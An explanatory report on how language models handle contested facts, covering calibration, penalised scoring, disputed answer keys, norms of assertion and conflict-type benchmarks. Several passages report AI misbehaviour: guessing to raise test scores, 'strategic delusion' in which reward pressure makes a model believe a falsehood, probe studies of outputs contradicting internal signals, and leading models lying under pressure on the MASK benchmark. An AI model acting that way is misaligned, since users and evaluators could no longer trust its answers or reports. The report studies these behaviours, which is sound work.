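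Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, based on how many appear in it exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. It could answer from a fixed list of facts and say "I don't know" to everything else, but it would then predict text poorly. Next-token training discourages poor calibration, because any simple rescaling of the probabilities that improved calibration would also lower the loss.

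Contested facts add a different kind of error. The proof assumes that the training text is true, and Kalai and colleagues mention errors copied from the text only as a further cause. A hundred documents give a birth year for the explorer, so the fact isn't rare. But a base model that learned the 70/30 split perfectly would still give the wrong year with probability 0.62.

Post-training can worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave an option was close to the fraction of options with that probability that were correct. Afterward, the match was much worse. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models in most of the families they tested put almost all their probability on one option. Mistral's models were an exception, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1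 and Qwen3 largely avoided the problem.

Given Wagner and Abend's distinction, the GPT-4 plots seem to show that the probabilities of the options stopped working as a measure of confidence, but not that GPT-4 could no longer estimate how likely it was to be right.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most.

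They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *c* then expects to earn

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 3 points at *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but 0.75/0.25 is 3) and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

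| Response about the explorer | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "1873" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Sampling by corpus share | 0.38 | −0.24 | −1.48 | −5.20 |
| Always "1871" | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that has weighed the sources should answer 1873 at the 0.75 threshold and decline at 0.9. Because wrong answers are penalized, a model that misjudges the evidence can lose points. A model that bases its confidence on each date's share of the corpus gives 1871 a 70% probability, so it answers 1871 at the 0.5 threshold and declines at 0.75. A model that counts all hundred documents as independent sources gives 1871 a probability close to 100%, so it answers 1871 even at 0.9 and loses an expected 7 points.

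An evaluator can test whether a model follows the rule without requiring it to state a number, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether it declines to answer when it should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. They also consider it important to put the threshold in the question, since otherwise the model has no indication of how cautious the evaluator wants it to be.

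However, "I don't know" describes the explorer's case badly, because the model can give both dates and identify the better-supported one. Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting every response into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is too crude, and their rule doesn't cover an answer that reports the dispute.

SimpleQA's grading discourages such answers. Under its instructions, a response is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. In one example, the question is which Dutch footballer scored in a World Cup match. A response that names the right player but adds, with some doubt, that a teammate also scored counts as incorrect. A model that wrote "most sources give 1871, but 1873 is probably right" would at least risk the same mark as one that wrote "1871".

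### How often do current models guess?

Some recent tests do penalize wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one with questions from business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, introduced the test and lists among its main aims rewarding a model for declining to answer rather than guessing wrongly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives each model three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers.

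The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. A leading model evidently doesn't have to guess often, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) ranked Carbon first on the firm's overall index.

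The choice of score can change which model looks best. In the autumn 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score with 54. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong overall. The last two rows below apply higher penalties to the same answers.

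| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | about 59 |
| 1 (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |
| 9 | about −130 | about 18 |

The higher penalties are somewhat unfair to Fable, which might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned them.

Artificial Analysis says the hallucination rate measures how often a model answers when it should have admitted ignorance, but the formula counts every wrong answer. A model that is sure of 1871 because it learned the date from seventy documents isn't guessing in the ordinary sense, yet its answer raises the rate as much as an invented date would. Teaching the model to decline when unsure wouldn't fix this error, because the model is sure. The test can't separate learned errors from guesses, so the rates are only an upper limit on guessing.

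### When the answer key is disputed

All these scores depend on the answer key being right. Suppose the person writing the key looks up the explorer in the encyclopedia and enters 1871. Always answering 1871 now scores 100%, sampling scores 70% and always answering 1873 scores zero. The Brier score for stating 0.8 for 1873 becomes 0.64, while stating the corpus share of 0.3 gives 0.09. A proper scoring rule doesn't correct a wrong key, because it rewards the best prediction of whatever the key contains.

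To guard against bad answer keys, SimpleQA required two people to reach the same answer independently, with sources from at least two different websites. Two of the explorer's seventy copies would pass that check. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

Wei and colleagues also tried to exclude disputed questions by requiring a single indisputable answer. They estimate that about 3% of the questions still have faulty or ambiguous answers. For example, Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The filter makes sense for a test of memory, but it makes a high score very weak evidence of how a model handles contested facts.

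Burleigh's study shows how calibration changes when the experts who set the answer key disagree. Three experts independently made each of the 2,100 grading decisions, and the key used the majority judgment. They all agreed on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on the other 213.

| Model | Calibration error, experts unanimous | Calibration error, experts split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.051 | 0.209 |
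| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.066 | 0.374 |

Claude Haiku's average stated confidence was lower when the experts split (83%) than when they agreed (91%). Burleigh points out that the majority judgment is an unreliable answer key for the split decisions and that the model's uncertainty about them is at least partly appropriate.

An unreliable key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose each expert is right on 70% of the hard decisions, independently of the others, and that either judgment is equally likely to be correct beforehand. In a two-to-one split, one vote on each side cancels out, which leaves a single expert's opinion, so the key is right 70% of the time. A model that states 80% and really is right 80% of the time will agree with that key in only

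0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of cases, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes. Its measured calibration error is 0.18, even though its true error is zero.

That is close to Claude Haiku's 0.209, but the 70% is an assumption, and the study doesn't show how often the majority was right. A key that was right 70% of the time would not fully explain Flash-Lite's result. Flash-Lite stated 98% confidence on average for the split decisions but agreed with the key on only about 61% of them. If it had been right 98% of the time, it would have agreed with such a key on 69% of them.

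An evaluator could ask models to predict the experts' split instead. A model that gives the majority judgment a probability of 67% on every split decision matches the three experts' split. But when scored against the majority's answers, it is right every time with only 67% confidence, so its calibration error is 0.33. Some researchers avoid this problem by calling a model calibrated if its probabilities match the proportions of annotators who chose each label. Wagner and Abend object that this confuses a label's popularity with its chance of being correct. If 70 of 100 judges agree and their mistakes are independent, their answer is almost certainly right, even though only 70% of them chose it.

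For a question like the explorer's, the answer key could assign a probability to each year. The evaluator would score the model's answer against each year and average the results, giving 1873 a weight of 0.8 and 1871 a weight of 0.2. Stating 0.8 for 1873 would again earn the best Brier score. But if the evaluator took the weights from a count of the documents, stating 0.3 would score best.

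## Which of the three answers is honest?

An answer key can show whether a model's answer is right, but not whether it is honest. In the explorer's case, weighing the sources gives 1873 a probability of 0.8, but whether "1873" is an honest reply depends on whether the model holds that view, or has views at all.

### Does a model believe anything about the year?

Evans and colleagues expect a good method of ascribing beliefs to an AI system to identify beliefs that predict the system's behavior when it acts competently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such beliefs exist using three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they asked a model 16 questions, including requests for probabilities, yes-or-no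 decisions and bets. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. With highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

So we can reasonably treat a capable model as having a degree of belief, at least about a case described in its prompt. This may not hold when the model recalls a fact from training, such as a birth year.

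A user who asks for a birth year and reads "1873" will take it as an assertion, so it makes sense to apply the rules of assertion to the answer, even though some philosophers doubt that models can assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the argument that assertion requires intentions, which models may lack. It also considers the reply that even "quasi-assertion" might pass on knowledge if a state of information reliably causes the sentence. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) calls chatbots "proto-asserters" that partly understand the rules of assertion.

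### What does a speaker need before asserting something?

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do" sounds absurd even though it could be true. He thought this was because a speaker who asserts something implies that they know it. Timothy Williamson turned this into a rule that speakers should assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes the evidence for the rule. People often respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", and a speaker who then says "well, probably" seems to be backing down. Many people also think it improper to say flatly that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery. Williamson attributes this to the speaker not knowing that it will lose.

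If even a lottery's odds are not enough for knowledge, neither is a probability of 0.8. Williamson's rule therefore forbids answering "1873" without qualification. Many critics find the rule too strict. Lackey requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe, and Weiner requires only that it be true. Stanley proposes a stricter rule, which requires certainty.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, defend one of the most permissive rules: say what you believe, even if you are far from certain. In one of their examples, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that a friend will bring Indian food and a 25% chance of Chinese. If someone asks what the friend will bring, "He'll bring Indian" sounds ordinary, but "He'll bring Chinese" would be strange.

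The table applies these rules to a model that gives 1873 a probability of 80%.

| Needed for assertion | "1873" | "1871" | "Probably 1873" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if the model is certain that the evidence favors 1873 |
| Knowledge | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if the model knows that the evidence favors 1873 |
| Reasonable belief | Allowed if 80% is enough | Not allowed | Allowed |
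| Truth | Allowed if 1873 is right | Allowed if 1871 is right | Allowed if the evidence does favor 1873 |
| Belief, in the weak sense | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

"Probably 1873" can satisfy every rule. A flat "1873" is harder to judge, and much depends on what the user expects. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a game show contestant who admits not knowing when the Seven Years' War started, but answers "1760" because the host tells them to guess. Nobody is misled, since everyone knows it is a guess, but someone looking up a birth year has no such warning. Goldberg's account, also in the encyclopedia, makes the standard depend on what people in a conversation can reasonably expect of each other. By that standard, a flat "1873" is fine in a quiz but probably too strong in a reference work. It honestly reports which year the model favors, but leaves out the one-in-five chance that the year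 is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether assertion has a single rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* explains. Turri, for example, ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each requires. On his view, a model that is 80% confident in the answer 1873 might be entitled to conjecture it but not to assert it.

Under Lackey's rule, an assertion can also be proper without being honest. The rule allows "selfless" assertions, in which a speaker has excellent evidence for a claim, fails to believe it for reasons unrelated to that evidence, and asserts it anyway. Suppose a model's training makes it confident of 1871, but documents in its prompt clearly support 1873. Lackey's rule would let it answer "1873" even though it doesn't believe that answer.

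*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a similar case, asking which sentences a speaker could say when her evidence supported a claim but she believed the opposite. The models answered that she could assert only what she believed. However, when they judged Moore's absurd sentences, they seemed to apply a remembered rule about the paradox instead of reasoning about the speaker. Knowing the rule is therefore weak evidence that a model follows it in its own answers.

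### Can different dates for different users all be honest?

A model that matches the corpus gives some users 1871 and others 1873, and no single degree of belief makes both answers honest. If it is 80% confident of 1873, it disbelieves the answer it gives to about 70 users in 100. If it takes its confidence from the corpus share and is 70% confident of 1871, it disbelieves the answer it gives to the other 30.

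A defender could say that each conversation has its own belief. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's belief can change as it reasons, so two conversations with the same model can end with different beliefs. If the model works through the documents and settles on 1871 in one conversation and 1873 in another, both answers may be sincere. But a model that samples by corpus share picks the year at random, and no reasoning in the conversation supports one date over the other.

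Even sincere answers can mislead. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who believes what she tells the public, while other staff know it is false. People might say the company lied even though she didn't.

Users also tend to assume that a model would give the same plain answer if asked again. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably repeat its answer. If a model gives one date 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two users who ask it the same question will get different dates 42% of the time.

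If a model has no beliefs and states a year, it is not honest by Evans and colleagues' definition, but it is not lying either. They define an AI lie as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth, and a year drawn at random isn't selected for anyone's benefit.

Matching the corpus is honest when the user knows that the model isn't making an assertion. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a student reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. With reasoning switched on, models were 53 percentage points more likely to say that this made sense than when she sincerely asserted the same words. Likewise, a model that writes a typical web page at a historian's request can include "born in 1871" without vouching for the date.

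### When is "sources disagree" misleading?

Suppose more records turn up and the model becomes 99% confident of 1873, but it still answers, "Some sources give 1871 and others give 1873." The sentence is true and the model believes it, so it meets Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty. But it suggests that the question is open when the model is almost certain of the date. Evans and colleagues' broader notion of truthfulness rules out using true statements to mislead. If honesty includes conveying the right degree of confidence, this answer isn't honest either.

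We can estimate how far such an answer misstates the model's confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measures a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give it from the response alone. Suppose readers take the bare report to mean 50% for each year and a flat "1873" to mean 100%.

| Model's confidence in 1873 | Misstatement by "sources disagree" | Misstatement by "1873" |
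|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 40 points |
| 80% | 30 points | 20 points |
| 99% | 49 points | 1 point |

Stating the best-supported answer as fact and reporting only the dispute are equally misleading at 75% confidence. Real readers will vary, but above some level of confidence, reporting only the dispute misleads more, even though it sounds more cautious. Adding a verdict, such as "1873 is probably right", removes most of the error at 80% confidence, but "probably" is too weak at 99%.

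A model that has no view about which year is right can honestly give the bare report.

### Should a model sound as sure as it is?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva want a model's wording to match its internal confidence. For a single claim, their score is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

In one study, researchers estimated a model's internal confidence by asking it the question again 20 times and counting the answers that didn't contradict the first. They lowered a model's score both for hedging when its answers were stable and for sounding certain when they varied. None of the five GPT and Gemini models they tested hedged under an ordinary prompt. Averaged across confidence levels, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and the best score with special prompting was 0.70.

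For the explorer, a sampler that states its dates without hedging scores 0.7 when it says 1871 and 0.3 when it says 1873, or 0.58 on average. A model that always answers "1873" scores a perfect 1. One that always answers "1873, with a probability of about 80%" scores only 0.8, even if 80% is its actual degree of belief. Wagner and Abend warn against this confusion of generation probability with confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states the missing assumption, which is that repeated sampling reveals a model's degree of belief only if the model samples answers in proportion to it.

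Yona, Aharoni and Geva acknowledge that other measures of internal confidence could replace repeated sampling. Their more basic claim is that a model's wording should follow its confidence, not its accuracy. They defend this with a thought experiment in which a model trained on text from online conspiracy communities has absorbed a false claim and is very confident of it. Because such claims are often wrong, a calibrated answer might have to be "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misreport the model's inner state. They call the property at stake truthfulness, but they mean conveying inner states truthfully, which this report calls honesty.

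The explorer's case can work the same way. Suppose a model has read only the seventy copies and is 99% confident of 1871, but its answers from text like this are right only 40% of the time. To be calibrated, the model should say "40%", but to be honest about its confidence it should say "99%". Yona, Geva and Matias call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can fix them. Williamson's defenders would similarly say that a speaker who reasonably but wrongly thinks they know has broken the rule but has an excuse.

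A good reply to the thought experiment is that a model can learn that its sources are skewed, which is evidence about the claim itself. If it has learned that its answers from such text are right 40% of the time, and has no other evidence about the year, it should lower its confidence in 1871 to about 40%. "I'm really not sure" is then both calibrated and honest. On this view, honesty and calibration conflict only when the model can't detect that its sources are poor, or can detect it but hasn't adjusted its confidence.

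This reply fits what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. A model that could have noticed the copying is negligent if it flatly asserts 1871, even if it is sincere.

This reply works only if the model can identify which of its beliefs came from the bad text. Otherwise it can only lower its confidence in everything, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva point out that hedging every answer equally is useless. A conspiracy corpus may also teach a model that mainstream sources are the skewed ones, so its judgment of sources may be no better than its other beliefs. And training the model to add "I'm not sure" may change only its wording, in which case the hedge would be useful to readers but wouldn't report what the model believes.

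Training can also make a model's belief less accurate. Evans and colleagues warn of "strategic delusion", in which a model rewarded both for honesty and for stating a particular falsehood can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. An answer key that gives 1871 could cause this unintentionally.

### Why do outputs and internal signals disagree?

To judge whether a model is honest, we need a way to find out what it believes. Researchers have tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Probes are often slightly more accurate than the model's own answers, so some researchers have suggested that models "know" the truth and say something else.

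Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked this with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement between the probe and the model's answers. In the explorer example, confabulation would mean that the model confidently answers 1871 while the probe is unsure. What they call "deception" would mean that the model confidently answers 1871 while the probe confidently and correctly indicates 1873. The third kind, heterogeneity, appears only across many questions, where the probe does better on some and the model's answers on others.

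Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On science exam questions, GPT-J's own answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but combining them gave 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked. Deception-like cases were common only on CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements. GPT-J's own answers there were right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results. They stress that "deception" in their sense doesn't show an intention to deceive.

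The method has a further problem with contested facts because its probe learns from answers that people have labeled as correct. If most of those answers are also the majority answers, the probe might learn to detect what most texts say. It could then indicate 1871 whatever the model believes.

Newer studies mostly compare stated confidence with internal confidence, and the match is usually poor. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models. Across individual questions, the correlation between the confidence a model stated and the probability it gave its answer averaged only 0.135. Approval or criticism in the prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal figure. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found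 that stated numbers were the worst calibrated of the measures it compared, and token probabilities the best. It also found that post-training improved the calibration of stated confidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that post-training made it worse.

Smolin and Wilder's results are more favorable. They inferred a model's beliefs from its answers to many questions and found that its stated probabilities matched those beliefs fairly well, especially in capable models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, who tested open models and used token probabilities as the internal measure. Post-training often pushes token probabilities close to 1, so they may be a poor measure of a model's beliefs.

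Extended reasoning doesn't settle which answer is honest. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the decisiveness of the wording in models' reasoning with three measures of internal confidence. On very hard expert questions, the decisiveness of QwQ-32B's wording averaged 0.55. Its internal confidence was 0.61 according to token probabilities, 0.70 according to repeated sampling and 0.82 according to a measure that also uses the model's hidden states. Depending on the measure, the model's wording either nearly matched its confidence or was much too hesitant. Part of the spread may come from differences in scale, since the token-based figure is a rescaled score and not a true probability, but a model may also have no single internal confidence to report.

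Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty either. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure.

### Which answers are honest, given what the model believes?

The table assumes that the user wants the explorer's birth year and takes the reply as the model's own assertion.

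| What the model believes | Samples by corpus share | "1873" | "Sources disagree" | "Sources disagree, but 1873 is probably right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873, at 80% | Dishonest when it says 1871 | Honest about the year, silent about the doubt | Withholds its view | Honest |
| 1873, at 99% | Dishonest when it says 1871 | Honest | Understates its confidence | Slightly understates its confidence |
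| 1871, at 99% | Dishonest when it says 1873 | Dishonest, even if correct | Understates its confidence | Dishonest, even if correct |
| Neither year is more likely | Claims a view it lacks | Claims a view it lacks | Honest | Claims a view it lacks |
| Nothing at all | Neither honest nor a lie | Neither honest nor a lie | Neither honest nor a lie | Neither honest nor a lie |

In the third row, "1871" would be an honest answer, but it is probably false. This is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Their other reason is that an evaluator can check a birth year against the records without first working out what the model believes.

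## When should a model name one answer, and when should it report a dispute?

A model that is 80% confident that the explorer was born in 1873 can honestly reply in several ways, from "probably 1873" to a full account of the sources. The best reply depends largely on why the sources disagree. For example, a disagreement caused by an outdated web page calls for a different reply than a moral disagreement.

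### Five kinds of conflict

Cattan and colleagues built the CONFLICTS benchmark from their 458 search queries and specified how a model should reply to each kind of conflict. They based these replies on how a person would typically handle the same search results.

| Type | Queries | Example | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | The *Titanic* set sail on "10 April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubt |
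| Complementary information | 115 | The "biggest" airport may be the largest by area or the busiest | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the debate and summarize the views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Pages say that 35, 37 or 38 countries recognize same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure, with older ones optional |
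| Misinformation | 5 | One page dates a television premiere to the day of the finale | Ignore the wrong page and answer from reliable ones |

The explorer's birth year doesn't fit well anywhere in this table, which has no type for a factual question with a probable but uncertain answer. If the seventy copies count as misinformation, the model should simply answer "1873". But the third type also includes questions on which historians have reached no consensus, so the right reply could equally be a neutral summary of the case for each year. With either reply, the reader wouldn't learn that 1873 is four times as likely as the other year but still has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

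Choosing a type can also settle a disputed question. The instructions that Cattan and colleagues gave the models use the question of Israel's capital as an example of misinformation, with Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the false one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem, but most countries do not recognize the city as the capital. Someone else might classify the question as one of conflicting opinions, and the expected reply would then be a neutral summary instead of one name.

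### How well do models follow the scheme?

Each query came with about nine Google search results. The researchers measured how often models correctly named the type of conflict and how often their answers matched the expected reply. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 examples.

The models named the right type for 53% to 65% of queries. Their answers matched the expected reply 59% to 68% of the time when they received only the query and the search results. But on questions with a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of their answers contained it, so the models usually found the right fact but often presented it badly. One answer correctly dated the premiere of *Prison Break*'s fifth season to April 4, 2017, then added that the season "was released on May 30, 2017", as if both dates were right.

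Telling the models the true type raised their scores by 24 points on average, while having them name the type themselves before answering raised scores by 9 points. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, the model that scored highest without help.

| Type of conflict | Query and results only | Model names the type first | Model is told the true type |
|---|---|---|---|
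| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Nearly all the benefit of naming the type came in cases where opinions or research findings conflicted. The score fell slightly when there was no conflict, perhaps because a model checking for disagreement sometimes reports disagreement that doesn't exist.

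Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test on 406 of the queries. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type of conflict 70.0% of the time, so sorting conflicts is still hard. Specialized models that only choose among fixed options were less accurate, at 50% to 67%, but they were cheap, costing at most 41 cents per thousand queries.

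Khatri and colleagues also had the older Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers. Its answers matched the expected reply 87.9% of the time when it wasn't told the type of conflict, 91.6% when it was given the type it had predicted, and 95.3% when it was given the true type. In the original study, the same model scored only 65.7% without the type. Most of that difference probably comes from Khatri and colleagues' more lenient judge, so the absolute scores don't mean much. Under a second judge, the true type still helped but the predicted type didn't. Knowing the cause of a conflict evidently improves answers, but it's less clear that models can identify the cause well enough to benefit.

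Five cases of misinformation were too few for a useful test, so Khatri and colleagues created more by planting a wrong answer in one search result for each of 96 queries without a conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 52% of the altered versions as misinformation, compared with 3% of the unaltered ones.

### Contradictory research and differences of opinion

The scheme's third type includes both "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" and "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", and a model is supposed to answer each with a neutral summary. Such a summary resembles Overton pluralism, and it suits the question about human nature, which no experiment will settle. But researchers can test paracetamol against placebo, and some of their studies are better than others.

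The rule even discourages a model from weighing the studies. Cattan and colleagues reviewed 40 failed answers, and the failures on this type included answers that gave several viewpoints but leaned strongly toward one. It is fair to count that as a failure on a question about human nature, but a user with a medical question may need an answer that leans toward the better evidence.

Some contradictions disappear when the question is more specific. Paracetamol relieves pain after many operations, but in a large trial of people with acute low back pain it did no better than a placebo. These findings are compatible, so a model should say which kind of pain the drug works for rather than report a dispute.

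*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats contradictory research very differently. Its benchmark has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. If the abstracts agree, the model should combine their findings. If they seem to disagree only because the studies used different conditions, such as different cell types, the model should give the finding that applies to the question. If none of the abstracts answers the question, the model should say so. For example, one question is about how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but its abstracts cover only how prolactin affects sodium.

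The remaining 780 questions have abstracts that contradict each other without explaining why. The model must choose one conclusion, justify it from the evidence and mention the opposing findings as limitations. It can't justify its choice by counting the studies on each side. The judge must fail an answer that lists the findings without ranking them or that declines to choose, even if declining is scientifically defensible. The rule is strict, but the researchers kept only questions on which reviewers thought one side had clearly better support, for instance because a randomized trial contradicted preliminary evidence.

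Eight models did poorly on these 780 questions. Even when the prompt identified the type of conflict and explained the rule, their conclusions matched the reviewers' in only 4% to 34% of cases. In an automated analysis of the failures, 69% of the answers chose no side. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models not to use "quality rankings", which they could have interpreted as a ban on weighing studies. But when the researchers clarified this for one model on 100 questions, the number of matches rose only from 6 to 9.

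Real contradictions are also less common than apparent ones. In the larger dataset behind the benchmark, an AI system classified 44,769 sets of abstracts as apparent conflicts and 8,890 as real ones. These labels are less reliable than the reviewed ones, and the dataset deliberately includes topics with opposing findings. Still, they suggest that a model should look for a difference in conditions before reporting that scientists disagree.

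### An answer that passes one benchmark and fails the other

One of the 780 questions is how a genetic variant, MTHFR 677TT, relates to the risk of colorectal cancer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B listed the opposing studies and left the question open. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that the variant is associated with a lower risk, citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) and a review from the abstracts. The reviewers had chosen a higher risk as the conclusion.

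CONFLICTS doesn't include this question, but its rules would probably class it as conflicting research. The table applies both sets of rules to three possible answers.

| Answer | CONFLICTS: neutral summary | Biomedical benchmark: justified choice | Biomedical benchmark: same conclusion as reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some studies find a higher risk and others a lower one." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
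| "The risk is lower, according to a meta-analysis, although some studies found a higher one." | Probably fail | Can pass | Fail |
| "The risk is higher", with a reason from the abstracts | Probably fail | Can pass | Pass |

Someone who has just received a genetic test result would learn little from the first answer. Zhang and colleagues are right to ask for more when the evidence favors one side. However, a meta-analysis usually outweighs the individual studies it pools, so it isn't obvious that the reviewers chose correctly here. In 42% of its failures, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not chosen, so a model can lose points for a reasonable judgment.

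Requiring a choice also had side effects. The instructions raised the share of answers that committed to one conclusion from 10.0% to 20.4%. But the share of answers with claims supported by the abstracts fell from 75.2% to 71.4%, and the share that stayed consistent throughout fell from 67.2% to 61.2%. Some answers gave unsupported reasons for their choice, and others withdrew the conclusion when discussing the limitations.

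### False balance

Neutral summaries do the most harm when the evidence is lopsided, because they make a settled question look open. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, documented this in coverage of global warming by four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They examined 340 news stories that discussed whether humans contribute to the warming:

| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of stories |
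|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to the view that natural fluctuations explain the warming | 53% |
| Gave both views but emphasized the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both views but emphasized the doubts | 6% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 6% |

Climate scientists broadly agreed by then that humans were contributing to global warming, so the balanced stories misrepresented the science. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that balance can replace fact-checking, since journalists often lack the time or expertise to check claims. A language model can take the same shortcut when it writes a neutral summary, listing two views without working out which is right.

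The paper also measured how newspapers covered calls for mandatory action on the climate. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science suffered from false balance, but objects that the paper mixes up scientific findings with views about what people ought to do. CONFLICTS puts research findings and opinions in one class, which risks a similar confusion. A model asked about climate policy should state plainly that humans are warming the planet, then describe the main views on what to do about it.

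Newspaper coverage has since improved. A follow-up led by Lucy McAllister, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, analyzed 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in five countries. According to Cosmos' *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, about nine in ten accurately reported the human contribution to climate change, though historically conservative outlets did significantly worse. But older articles remain online, and a model may still learn from them.

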